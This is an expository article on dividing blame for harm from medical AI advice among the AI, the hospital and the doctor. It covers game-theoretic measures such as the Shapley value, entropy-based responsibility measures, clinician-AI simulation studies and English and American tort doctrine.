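| Average participation | 0.264 | 0.229 | 0.3 | 0.793 |

Marginal contribution assigns more than twice as much blame as there was preventable harm, but it can also assign too little. In one of the researchers' simulations, four agents could improve the result only if at least two of them changed course, so marginal contribution assigned no blame to any of them. The Banzhaf index assigned the four agents more total blame than the loss they could have avoided.

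Average participation never assigns too much blame in total, but it usually leaves some unassigned. In the simulations, it assigned much less when more agents had to cooperate. The hospital's share of the assigned blame is also larger, at 29% compared with 19% under the Shapley value, because average participation gives every member of a group that makes any difference an equal part of what the group could have done.

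### When better conduct brings more blame

A rule has performance monotonicity if it never gives a party more blame for better conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can have performance monotonicity, efficiency, symmetry and *invariance* all at once. Invariance means that a party gets no blame if its conduct makes no difference to what any group could achieve.

The proof uses a two-player game, which we can restate in medical terms. Suppose a patient will certainly come to harm unless an AI or a doctor treats her. If either gives a half dose, the risk of harm is 55%, whatever the other does. Otherwise, a full dose from either prevents the harm.

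At first, neither the AI nor the doctor treats the patient. Either could have prevented the harm alone, so symmetry and efficiency require that each get 0.5 of the blame. Now suppose the AI gives a half dose and the doctor still does nothing. The risk falls from 100% to 55%, but the doctor can no longer change it. Under invariance, he therefore gets no blame, and under efficiency the AI gets all 0.55. The AI's blame has risen from 0.5 to 0.55 although its conduct has improved, which violates performance monotonicity. The Shapley value satisfies symmetry, efficiency and invariance, so it cannot satisfy performance monotonicity.

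The researchers also tested this in a simulated grid where one agent moved a figure and a second agent could override its moves. The penalty was 0.5 for stepping on a dangerous square and 0.05 for each override. The overseer planned its overrides using an estimate of how often the other agent made good moves. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overseer received the least blame when this estimate was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, it could have reduced its blame by misjudging the other agent.

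A smaller example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a doctor who can override an AI. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice about 15 of every 100 patients, and each uncorrected error counts as a loss of 1. The doctor can catch every error by reviewing the advice, but the time each review takes counts as a loss of 0.1. The average loss per patient is 0.15 if he reviews nothing and 0.1 if he reviews everything, so with this AI he should review everything. The best possible team would have a flawless AI and no reviews.

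| Doctor's conduct | Loss per patient | Doctor's Shapley value | Doctor's marginal contribution | Doctor's average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Reviews nothing | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.042 |

The Shapley value gives the diligent doctor twice as much blame as the negligent one. When the doctor reviews everything, the only loss is the time spent on reviews, which is 0.1. Removing that loss would require the AI to make no errors and the doctor to stop reviewing, so each gets half the blame, or 0.05. When the doctor reviews nothing, the AI could remove the whole loss by making no errors, while he could remove only 0.05 by reviewing. His share is the average of what he would remove if his behavior were corrected before the AI's (0.05) and after it (0), which is 0.025. The Shapley value therefore blames the diligent doctor for half the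 time spent on a precaution that the AI's errors made necessary.

This happens because the loss includes the doctor's time. If we count only harm to patients, the doctor who reviews everything gets no blame under any of these rules. In the discharge case, which counts only harm, the hospital's Shapley value also falls to 0 if the hospital restores the check. A hospital that wants to encourage doctors to override bad advice should therefore use the Shapley value only to divide harm. To judge how well doctors supervise an AI overall, it would do better to use marginal contribution or average participation.

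Research on tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, is more favorable to the Shapley value. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the Shapley value and the NESS test both give people the best incentives when they act at the same time, whereas the but-for test can lead them to settle on inefficient conduct. This need not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because damages normally compensate the victim's loss, while the loss in the grid also included the overseer's own costs.

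Overriding an AI also affects what happens later, so it is harder to say what an override would have achieved. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. In one case the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step. The researchers attributed 45.6% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. They used the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI. The effect of a single missed override can therefore include the effects of many later decisions, some of them the AI's.

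### Blame when the facts are uncertain

So far we have assumed that we know how each party behaves. In practice, a hospital would have to estimate how often its doctors discharge patients when the AI recommends admission. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate typically gave a party too much blame, and that the problem grew as the estimate became more uncertain.

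One way to satisfy Blackstone consistency is to consider every pattern of behavior that fits the evidence and assign each party the lowest blame it would have under any of these patterns. If the true pattern is among those considered, no party receives more than its true share of blame.

Suppose the hospital knows only that between 10% and 30% of doctors would discharge this patient against correct advice. At 10%, the Shapley values are 0.333 for the AI, 0.158 for the hospital and 0.408 for the doctor. At 30%, they are 0.25, 0.175 and 0.475. The values add up to 0.9 in both cases. Taking the lowest figure for each party gives the AI 0.25, the hospital 0.158 and the doctor 0.408. These add up to about 0.817, which leaves 0.083 of the blame unassigned.

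The amount of blame left over grows with the uncertainty. In the simulations, uncertainty changed the results of average participation less than those of the Shapley value, but average participation assigned less blame. The cautious version of marginal contribution assigned none even when the uncertainty was small. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame can also encourage bad behavior. If uncertainty lowers a party's blame, that party has a reason to keep poor records. A hospital could avoid this by counting any gaps in the logs against whoever controls them.

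### What a party could have guaranteed

The Shapley value divides whatever measure of group blame we give it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They represent events as a game in which players move in turn, sometimes without knowing what others have done. A group can be responsible in any of three ways:

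- *Forward responsibility*: the group could have guaranteed from the start that the harm would not occur.
- *Strategic backward responsibility*: at some point in the actual course of events, the group could have guaranteed this, given what it knew.
- *Causal backward responsibility*: the group could have prevented the harm if everybody else had kept to their actual strategies.

In each case, only the smallest groups that meet the condition count as responsible. Baier and colleagues prove a link between forward and strategic responsibility for games in which players remember their own past moves. A group could have guaranteed safety from the start exactly when, in every course of events that ends in harm, the group or some part of it is strategically responsible. They then divide responsibility among the players with the Shapley value.

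In the discharge case, the doctor could have guaranteed the patient's safety by admitting her. The AI could not, because the doctor might have ignored correct advice, and the hospital could not, because the check might have failed. Even together, the AI and the hospital could not have ruled out harm. The doctor therefore has all of the forward and strategic responsibility. For causal responsibility, we hold fixed the doctor's response type and whether the check would have worked. This gives the same situations as before, and averaging them again gives shares of 32%, 19% and 49%. The doctor's share is about half as large when it is based on what would have happened instead of what he could have guaranteed.

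Baier and colleagues find a similar contrast in a story about three guards. The first loads a gun for the second, who declines to fire it, and the third shoots a prisoner dead. The third guard has all of the strategic responsibility because he could have refused to shoot. But if he would not have fired unless the first guard had loaded the gun, the first guard has half of the causal responsibility. An AI whose advice prompts a doctor to act is in much the same position as the first guard.

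Influence also affects causal responsibility when nobody gives advice. In another of their examples, three people need first aid after an accident, and four bystanders arrive in turn. Each can help one victim, but only the first does. The fourth would have helped if the third had. The third has 2/3 of the causal responsibility, while the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

This approach does not distinguish producing a harm from being ready to produce it. Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for breaking the bottle, even though Suzy's rock hit it first. They object to Halpern's use of a situation in which Billy's rock misses, because no player can choose for it to miss. They argue that if two assassins fire at the same moment, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrives first. This is persuasive as a judgment of the assassins' conduct, but it leaves out whose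 bullet killed the victim, which a court may want to know.

A recent approach by Mu and Najib works in the opposite direction. They keep a group's conduct as it was, assume that everyone else does their best to prevent the harm, and assign the group the probability of harm that remains. In their example of two cars on an icy junction, there is a 0.12 probability of a crash even if both brake, so the cars share only the other 0.88. In the discharge case, starting with everyone acting rightly and adding the mistakes gives the same Shapley values (0.292, 0.167 and 0.442) as starting with everyone acting wrongly and correcting them one by one.

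Mu and Najib also prove that their shares meet several requirements, including efficiency, symmetry and a form of monotonicity. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because this form of monotonicity concerns the outcome, not the party's conduct. For example, a party cannot have less responsibility for a crash within two minutes than for a crash within one minute. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Shapley value to individual actions instead of whole parties. The shares add up to the rise in risk above a safe baseline. A hospital could use this to find out which of an AI's outputs during a patient's stay contributed most to the harm.

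### Successive wrongdoers in tort law

Courts already divide damages among people who contributed to a harm one after another. In a typical case, a driver hits a pedestrian, and a surgeon's mistake then worsens the injury. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to such cases. They consider damage that has already happened, and focus more on dividing it fairly than on the incentives the division creates.

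Suppose the driver's carelessness caused $60,000 of damage and the surgeon's mistake added $40,000. Without the driver, the pedestrian would never have needed surgery, so the surgeon alone would have caused no damage. If we add the driver first, he contributes $60,000 and the surgeon $40,000. If we add the surgeon first, the surgeon contributes nothing and the driver the full $100,000. Averaged over the two orders, the driver owes $80,000 and the surgeon $20,000, so the driver pays for the original injury and they split the additional damage equally.

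Equal sharing seems wrong if the surgeon was much more careless than the driver. The *weighted Shapley value* solves this by giving each party a weight, such as its degree of fault. If the surgeon's weight is three times the driver's, the surgeon pays $30,000 of the additional $40,000, and the driver pays $70,000 in total. Ferey and Dehez show that this method matches the two steps in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law. A court first divides the damage according to who caused which part, then divides the jointly caused part according to responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the results also seem to fit some earlier court decisions.

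The weights matter because many divisions are defensible. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, the same two economists call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. They prove that weighted Shapley values always give acceptable judgments, and that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. If a group may object to paying for more harm than it could have prevented, any division of the discharge case is acceptable if it assigns at most 78% to the AI, at most 50% to the hospital and at least 11% to the doctor.

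The figures of 32%, 19% and 49% therefore depend on treating the three parties as equally at fault. If a jury gave the hospital, because it skipped the check, twice the weight of the AI or the doctor, the hospital's share would rise to 27%, while the AI's would fall to 29% and the doctor's to 44%.

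## How much of the decision came from the advice

The Shapley value divides a harm according to what each party could have prevented. It doesn't measure how much the AI's recommendation influenced the doctor's choice. Researchers have tried to measure this either by examining how closely people's decisions track a system's output or by simulating what everyone would have done if one action had been different.

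### The uncertainty that the AI leaves open

If we can predict a person's decisions perfectly from a system's output, the person seems to have added nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a number using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H stands here for entropy, not harm, and p(x) is the probability of each possible result. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. The human share is then

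human share = H(Z | everything the automation observed, concluded and selected) / H(Z)

where Z is the action finally taken and the vertical bar means "given". The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know everything about the automation. If a person makes the final choice X after seeing the system's output Y, the formula reduces to

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the output settles the choice and 1 if the choice is independent of the output.

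In the discharge case, suppose the AI recommends discharge for half of all patients and admission for the other half, and doctors discharge 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. They discharge 55% of patients overall, so their decisions have an entropy of 0.993 bits. Once we know the recommendation, the entropy is 0.469 bits if it was to discharge and 0.722 bits if it was to admit, for an average of 0.595 bits. The human share is 0.595 / 0.993, or about 60%.

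Douer and Meyer developed the measure for people who design systems, and their main example is a weapon that needs an operator's approval to fire. They wanted an average over many future decisions, which Chockler and Halpern's method of counting changes cannot provide. If the operator is rational and has the same aims as the designers, the human share depends mostly on how well the operator tells real targets from false ones compared with the automation. It drops below 20% when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. The share is 0 for an operator who sits in a closed room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, even though he has authorized every shot.

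*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students acting as factory inspectors. In each trial, the student saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether it was a defective item. A red or green light showed whether a computer had classified the item as defective. The first experiment, with 60 students, varied how well the students and the computer could tell good items from bad. In the second, all 30 students were poor at telling them apart. They used two accurate systems, one of which was set to miss almost no defects and so raised many false alarms.

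| Experiment | Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| First | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Strong | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Weak | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Weak | Accurate, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The predictions were within 13 percentage points in four of the six conditions. They were far too low when weak judges had an accurate system with the same aims, because these students relied too much on their own judgment. In the first experiment, they would have done better by following the system's advice every time. Because they misused good advice, their measured share was 46%, compared with 12% for an ideal user.

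### Erratic doctors and constant advice

The students' results point to a serious objection. Under the formula, the human's share includes all the variation that the AI's output doesn't explain, whether it comes from judgment or whim. A doctor who tossed a coin for every patient would have a share of 100%. Even a doctor who followed the AI except for one patient in ten, chosen at random, would have a share of 47%.

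The ResQu formula can also attribute influence to an AI that had none. Suppose half of all patients are ill, the AI and the doctor are each right 90% of the time, and the doctor never looks at the AI's output. Their conclusions still usually match, because both depend on the patient's condition. Knowing the AI's output therefore makes the doctor's decisions easier to predict, and his share falls to 68% because the formula doesn't separate new information from information the two have in common. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much the AI's information adds to what the human already knows.

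The worst problem in dividing responsibility for harm arises when the advice never varies. If the AI recommended discharge for every patient, its advice would explain none of the differences between the doctors' decisions. The human share would then be 100%, even though doctors in the discharge case send home 90% of ill patients with this advice and 60% without it.

| Doctor | AI | Human share |
|---|---|---|
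| Responds as in the discharge case | Recommends discharge for half of patients | 60% |
| Responds as in the discharge case | Recommends discharge for 90% of patients | 75% |
| Responds as in the discharge case | Always recommends discharge | 100% |
| Always follows the AI | Recommends discharge for half of patients | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | Recommends discharge for half of patients | 100% |
| Always discharges | Recommends discharge for half of patients | undefined (0/0) |

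In the first three rows the doctors respond to each recommendation in the same way, and only the AI's pattern of recommendations differs. A vendor could lower its measured influence by selling a system that made the same recommendation for everyone. Douer and Meyer built the measure to warn designers when a human's presence is only a formality, and it suits that purpose, but it is a poor basis for dividing blame.

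### The human share of a single decision

We also learn little from an average over many decisions about the one that caused the harm. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorized trading. It had failed to act on a warning from its risk system, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. We cannot use entropy to answer this, because a single event has no distribution from which to calculate it. Douer and Meyer propose two other figures.

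The first measure is the human's share in forming the estimate behind the decision. It compares the probabilities supported by the system's output alone, by the human's own information alone, and by both together.

human share = distance(both, system alone) / [distance(both, system alone) + distance(both, human alone)]

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system's alert implies a 72% chance of a real problem, what the human sees implies 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The combined estimate is much closer to the human's, so the human share is 79%.

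The second figure measures how reasonable the action was, given the combined estimate. If U is the expected value of an action, it is

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

In the example, the human ignored the alert and the problem turned out to be real. Ignoring it was still the best choice at the time, so the reasonableness of that choice is 1.

In the earlier calculation of the doctor's blame, the chance of illness was 20% based on the file alone, and the AI's clearance lowered it to 5%. If 10% of all patients are ill, the same clearance without the file would imply a chance of about 2.3%, and the doctor's share is 24%. If 20% of all patients are ill, the file adds no information about the chance of illness, and the doctor's share is 0, the same as if he had never opened it.

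The reasonableness of the doctor's decision depends on the scale we use for costs. Suppose that sending an ill patient home costs 20 and keeping a healthy one costs 1. At a 5% chance of illness, discharge has an expected cost of 1 and admission has an expected cost of 0.95, so the reasonableness of discharge is 95%. If we multiply both costs by ten, this falls to 61%, although the choice is the same. Both figures are also based on the assumption that the doctor should have combined the evidence perfectly, and neither measures how he actually reasoned.

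The doctor's share is 60%, 24% or 0%, depending on what we measure and how common the illness is. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in mathematical research, warns that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless we specify what it measures.

### Effects that pass through other people's choices

We can avoid confusing influence with agreement by asking what would have happened if the AI had acted differently, but the answer can still mislead when several parties act in turn. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI suggests a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient does badly. Another suggestion might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to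 step in. These are different failures by the AI, and the total effect of its suggestion does not distinguish them.

They separate the two by comparing three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the other suggestion, and everybody responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI makes its actual suggestion, and everything happens as it did.
3. The AI makes its actual suggestion, but the clinician makes the choices from the first version. The AI's later choices stay as they were.

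The difference in outcome between the third version and the second is the *clinician-specific effect*, the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

The researchers measured this in a simulation. In each of up to 20 rounds, an AI chose one of eight treatments, and the patient received it unless the clinician overrode the choice. A trust setting controlled how often the clinician did so. For failed treatments, the researchers identified each single change of action that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even at a fairly high trust setting of 0.6, close to 40% of these changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 75 percentage points. Much of the AI's apparent effect on the patient therefore came through its effect on the clinician.

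In the discharge case, the AI's advice can affect the patient only through the doctor. Given that the harm occurred, the probability that correct advice would have prevented it is 7/9. The probability is also 7/9 if we keep the wrong advice but have the doctor do what he would have done after correct advice. The method identifies the route that the influence took, but for a system that only advises, that route always goes through the person advised.

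In later work, Triantafyllou and colleagues split the whole effect of an action into parts. In the sepsis case described earlier, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation, and the clinician missed a chance to override it. The better choice was vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The researchers calculate the effect of an override in two stages. They first leave the ventilation in place but let the clinician and the AI make the later choices they would have made after an override, which gives a 37.4% chance of success. They then let the patient's condition respond to the override too, which raises the chance to 82%. Dividing 37.4 by 82 gives the 45.6% reported earlier for later choices, and leaves 54.4% for the patient's condition.

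The order of the stages matters, so starting with the patient's condition could give a different split. In another experiment by the same researchers, the effect through later choices and the effect through the surroundings, measured separately, did not add up to the total. The calculation also depends on assumptions about how chance would have played out after an override.

Under the Shapley value, the 45.6% divides into 26.5% for the AI's later choices and 19.1% for the clinician's own. The researchers suggest using this split when a clinician might be expected to foresee how vasopressors would affect the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding, which is everything except the 26.5% that passes through the AI's later choices.

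Across 8,728 alternative actions, the part of the effect that passed through the clinician shrank as his trust in the AI rose, reaching zero when he trusted it completely, while the AI's part grew. This makes sense as a description of who chose the treatments, because a clinician who never overrides the AI makes no choices of his own. As a measure of responsibility, it has the same weakness as the entropy share, because a clinician can reduce his share to zero by approving everything.

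In another of their experiments, which is closer to pure advice, a language model planned for two simulated agents that delivered objects on a grid. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method attributed none of the effect to the planner, because the planner could not move anything itself. It attributed all of the part of the effect that passed through later choices to the agent that made the delivery. An AI that can only advise a doctor would also get no share for its later advice. The sepsis AI gets a share because the patient receives its treatment by default. If a hospital changed the default so that nothing happened until the clinician signed, the AI would lose that share even if the patient got the same treatment every time.

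### Influence on doctors who reject the advice

Doctors can do more than accept or ignore a recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which five specialists had already rated. The researchers randomly assigned each physician an AI that recommended one treatment, listed two or three to consider, or listed some to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

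The AI had outperformed the original doctors across thousands of past patients, but it was weak on these cases. Always following its single recommendation would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation did far better, making the best choice 56.3% of the time. Physicians without advice did so 47.1% of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped.

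Physicians took some account of the advice, since the share who chose the AI's exact plan rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it. The researchers also looked at plans one step away from the AI's, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. Physicians chose these neighboring plans less often than they did unaided when the advice was good (21.3% compared with 48.7%), but more often when it was poor (38.8% compared with 25.5%). The increase was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, neighboring plans were also much more likely to be the best choice than plans further away.

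Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. They think a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and move part of the way toward it. There is little direct evidence for this, since only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again. But something moved the physicians toward plans the AI had not named, mainly when the AI's own plan was poor.

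The same experiment found signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The increase in physicians choosing the AI's exact plan was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. Similarly, when the AI wrongly listed good treatments among those to avoid, the share of physicians who chose them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

To measure automation bias as influence, we need to know what people would have done without the machine. Measured this way, the influence of the wrong recommendation in the discharge case was 30 percentage points. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, use a looser test. Three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models on 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them, and the researchers counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance. They found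 such cases even for a model that displayed its reasoning and sources. But one answer always ranks first, even if all three are wrong, and saying how willing one would be to adopt an answer is different from making a decision about a patient.

### What a log of acceptances and overrides misses

Much of the evidence in a dispute over AI advice will come from a log that records whether the doctor accepted or overrode each recommendation. Treating every acceptance as the AI's doing overstates its influence, because some doctors would have made the same choice without the advice. In the discharge case, this is true of two-thirds of the doctors who accept the recommendation to discharge. In the sepsis experiment, 8.0% of physicians chose the AI's plan without seeing the advice, and 26.8% chose it with the advice. If the advice didn't deter anyone who would otherwise have chosen the plan, about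 three in ten of those who chose it with the advice would have chosen it anyway.

The label "overridden" understates the AI's influence. A log of the sepsis experiment would record 73.2% of decisions made with a single recommendation as overrides, including those of physicians who had moved to a plan next to the AI's. A reader of that log could conclude that the AI had nothing to do with the outcome, whether one of those plans harmed the patient or saved them. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that studies should measure partial shifts too, rather than sort decisions into just "followed" and "not followed".

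A hospital could measure the advice's influence by having doctors write down a provisional plan before they see the AI's recommendation, then comparing it with what they finally order. This would distinguish a doctor who had already decided to discharge the patient from one who moved halfway toward the AI's recommendation. It would still miss some influence, because doctors may think differently when they know a recommendation is coming. One physician in the sepsis experiment reported spending longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

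## Responsibility by role and legal duty

To judge whether a doctor should have relied on an AI, we need to know more than how closely his decisions track its output. Courts usually start with each party's role. They then ask whether the party failed to do what that role required, and whether the harm was of the kind its duty was meant to prevent.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *role-responsibility*, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for the tasks and duties that come with a position. In their analysis, a party is liable for a harm only if it had a relevant duty, it helped to cause the harm, and other conditions hold. Porter and colleagues warn against blaming only the person nearest the harm, typically the human who supervises the AI, because this can make that person a scapegoat. They argue that the AI cannot bear legal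 liability because it is not a legal person and has no duties, so liability for its part in the harm must fall on the people and institutions around it.

### Free choices and false advice

The causes of any harm stretch back indefinitely, so lawyers need somewhere to stop tracing them. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts and ordinary people usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette in bracken. As the flames are dying out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The fire would not have happened without the cigarette, but Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused it.

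The last person to act is not always the cause of the harm. If that person was mistaken, under threat or not in control of himself, earlier causes still count. Hart and Honoré also treated giving somebody a reason to act as a separate ground of responsibility. People can refuse, so someone who talks or tricks another person into doing harm does not produce it the way a match produces a fire, but he is still responsible for inducing it.

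A doctor who acts on false advice from an AI chooses freely but is not fully informed. He sends an ill patient home because he believes the patient is well, and unlike the man with the petrol, he doesn't want the harm. His decision therefore doesn't settle whether the advice helped cause the harm. The result would be different if a blood test had shown him that the patient was ill and he had used the AI's recommendation as an excuse to free a bed.

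Between these extremes, the doctor may have been ignorant only because he didn't read the file. He was careless, but he still didn't make an informed choice, so both he and whoever answers for the AI may be responsible. Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them, and it applies only if the advice was one of the doctor's reasons. If he discharges every patient without looking at the AI's advice, the AI has not induced his decisions.

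### What the advice was for

English courts have developed detailed rules for advisors, mostly in disputes about money. The House of Lords case *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as *SAAMCO*, concerned valuers who had carelessly overvalued properties that lenders accepted as security. The lenders would not have lent had they known the true values. The property market then fell, which greatly increased their losses, and the Court of Appeal held the valuers liable for those losses too. The valuers argued that they had estimated a price on a particular day and had not undertaken to predict future prices.

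Lord Hoffmann began by asking what kind of loss the valuers' duty covered. A valuer supplies one piece of information for the lender's decision and usually knows little about the lender's other reasons for making the loan. According to The Lawyer's *The top 10 cases of 1996*, a valuer who only supplies a figure owes at most the difference between that figure and the true value. One who advises on whether to lend can owe the whole loss. Suppose a valuer who only supplies a figure values an £800,000 property at £1 million. The lender lends £900,000, the market falls, and the property sells for £400,000. The lender has lost £500,000, but the valuer owes at most £200,000.

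Lord Hoffmann illustrated the principle with a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor examines it carelessly and says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have avoided and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The advice is a but-for cause of the injury. But *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations* records that Lord Hoffmann considered the doctor not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the advice had been correct.

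The phrase "if the advice had been correct" can mean two things. The but-for test leaves the knee as it was and changes the advice to match it, so the doctor says that the knee is bad. Lord Hoffmann's test leaves the advice as it was and changes the knee to match it, so the mountaineer climbs with a good knee. We can apply both tests to the discharge case by adding a variable I, which is 1 if the patient is ill:

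H = I ∧ D ∧ (¬K ∨ ¬C)

To apply the but-for test, we keep the patient ill (I = 1) and change the AI's recommendation from discharge to admission. To apply Lord Hoffmann's test, we keep the recommendation to discharge and make the patient healthy (I = 0). She then comes to no harm in this model, whatever the type of doctor, so the harm is one that the advice should have guarded against. If a car had hit her on her way home, the advice could still be a but-for cause of her injury, but the injury would fail Lord Hoffmann's test because a healthy patient would have been hit too. We apply Lord Hoffmann's test after the but-for test because by itself it would also count advice that made no difference to the doctor.

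The UK Supreme Court applied this reasoning to medicine in *Khan v Meadows* (2021). A doctor had failed to tell a woman that she carried the gene for haemophilia, and her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She argued that the doctor was liable for all the consequences of the pregnancy. Browne Jacobson's *The scope of a doctor's duty of care* (2021) reports that the court held the doctor liable only for the costs of the haemophilia. If the doctor's advice had been right and the woman had not carried the gene, her son would still have been autistic.

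Under the test, an advisor sometimes owes nothing. The UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017) concerned a solicitor who drew up papers stating that a £200,000 loan would pay to develop a disused heating tower. The borrower planned to use the money to buy the building from his own company, so that the company could repay its bank debt. The lender would have refused the loan if he had known this, and he lost nearly all his money. But £200,000 was not enough to complete the development, so he would have lost his money even if it had been spent as the papers said. The solicitor's firm therefore owed him nothing for the loss.

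The UK Supreme Court has since made the test less mechanical. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), accountants had wrongly told a lender that it could use a particular accounting method. The lender relied on this advice to enter into long-term financial contracts, and paid over £32 million to get out of them when the mistake came to light. The court held that an advisor's duty depends on the purpose of the advice, judged objectively, and that Lord Hoffmann's test is only a way of checking the answer. The accountants' advice was meant to show whether the lender could safely use the method in its business, so the loss fell within their duty. The court still halved the damages because the lender had been too ambitious in its use of the contracts.

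The judges disagreed about whether this is a question of causation. Lord Leggatt thought it was, and asked whether what made the advice wrong also caused the loss. Lord Burrows emphasized a fair allocation of risk between the parties. Lord Leggatt's approach is closer to the formal accounts because a causal model can represent it. The majority's approach depends on the purpose of the advice, which no such model contains.

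The purpose of the advice could decide a dispute over medical AI. If the hospital bought its AI to judge which patients were medically fit to leave, harm to an ill patient is exactly the risk that the advice was supposed to prevent. But if the AI only forecasts how many beds will be free tomorrow, and the doctor treats "likely to leave" as a medical opinion, the developer has a good argument that the harm is outside its duty. Either the doctor misused the forecast, or the hospital displayed it in a way that invited the mistake. Because the court judges purpose objectively, small print saying the output is "for information only" would not necessarily settle the question.

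### Warning the person who decides

Under American courts' *learned intermediary* rule, a prescription drug manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors, who know the patients and can weigh the risk. If the warning was inadequate, the manufacturer can be liable, but the patient usually has to show that a proper warning would have changed the doctor's decision. This fits Hart and Honoré's principle, since responsibility passes to the doctor only when he has the information he needs.

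If a court extended the rule to AI advice, the accuracy of the developer's published error rates would matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the AI cleared 20% of ill patients, and a cleared patient's chance of illness fell from 20% to 5%. Suppose the developer had wrongly told doctors that the AI cleared only 5% of ill patients. Out of 100 such patients, a doctor would expect it to clear 1 of the 20 who were ill and, as before, 76 of the 80 who were healthy, so he would put a cleared patient's chance of illness at 1.3%.

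The false error rate could change the doctor's decision. If, as before, sending an ill patient home is 20 times as bad as admitting a healthy one, the doctor should discharge whenever the chance of illness is below about 4.8%. A doctor who followed this rule would discharge the patient if he relied on the false error rate but admit her if he had the true one, so the developer would have a poor case for blaming him.

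The rule fits AI less well in other respects. A drug warning often identifies the patients at risk, but doctors can't use an AI's overall error rate to work out which of its recommendations are wrong. The hospital may also receive a warning about the AI and never pass it on to the doctors. The reasoning behind the rule is much weaker if the developer knows that doctors will approve recommendations too quickly to weigh any risk.

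### Percentages and who pays

When several parties have failed in their duties, an American jury often assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. Section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two factors for the jury to consider. The first is the nature of each party's conduct, including whether it knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The first factor resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, and the second resembles the measures of causal contribution. Section 8 has no formula for combining them, so two juries could hear the same evidence and reach different percentages without either making an error.

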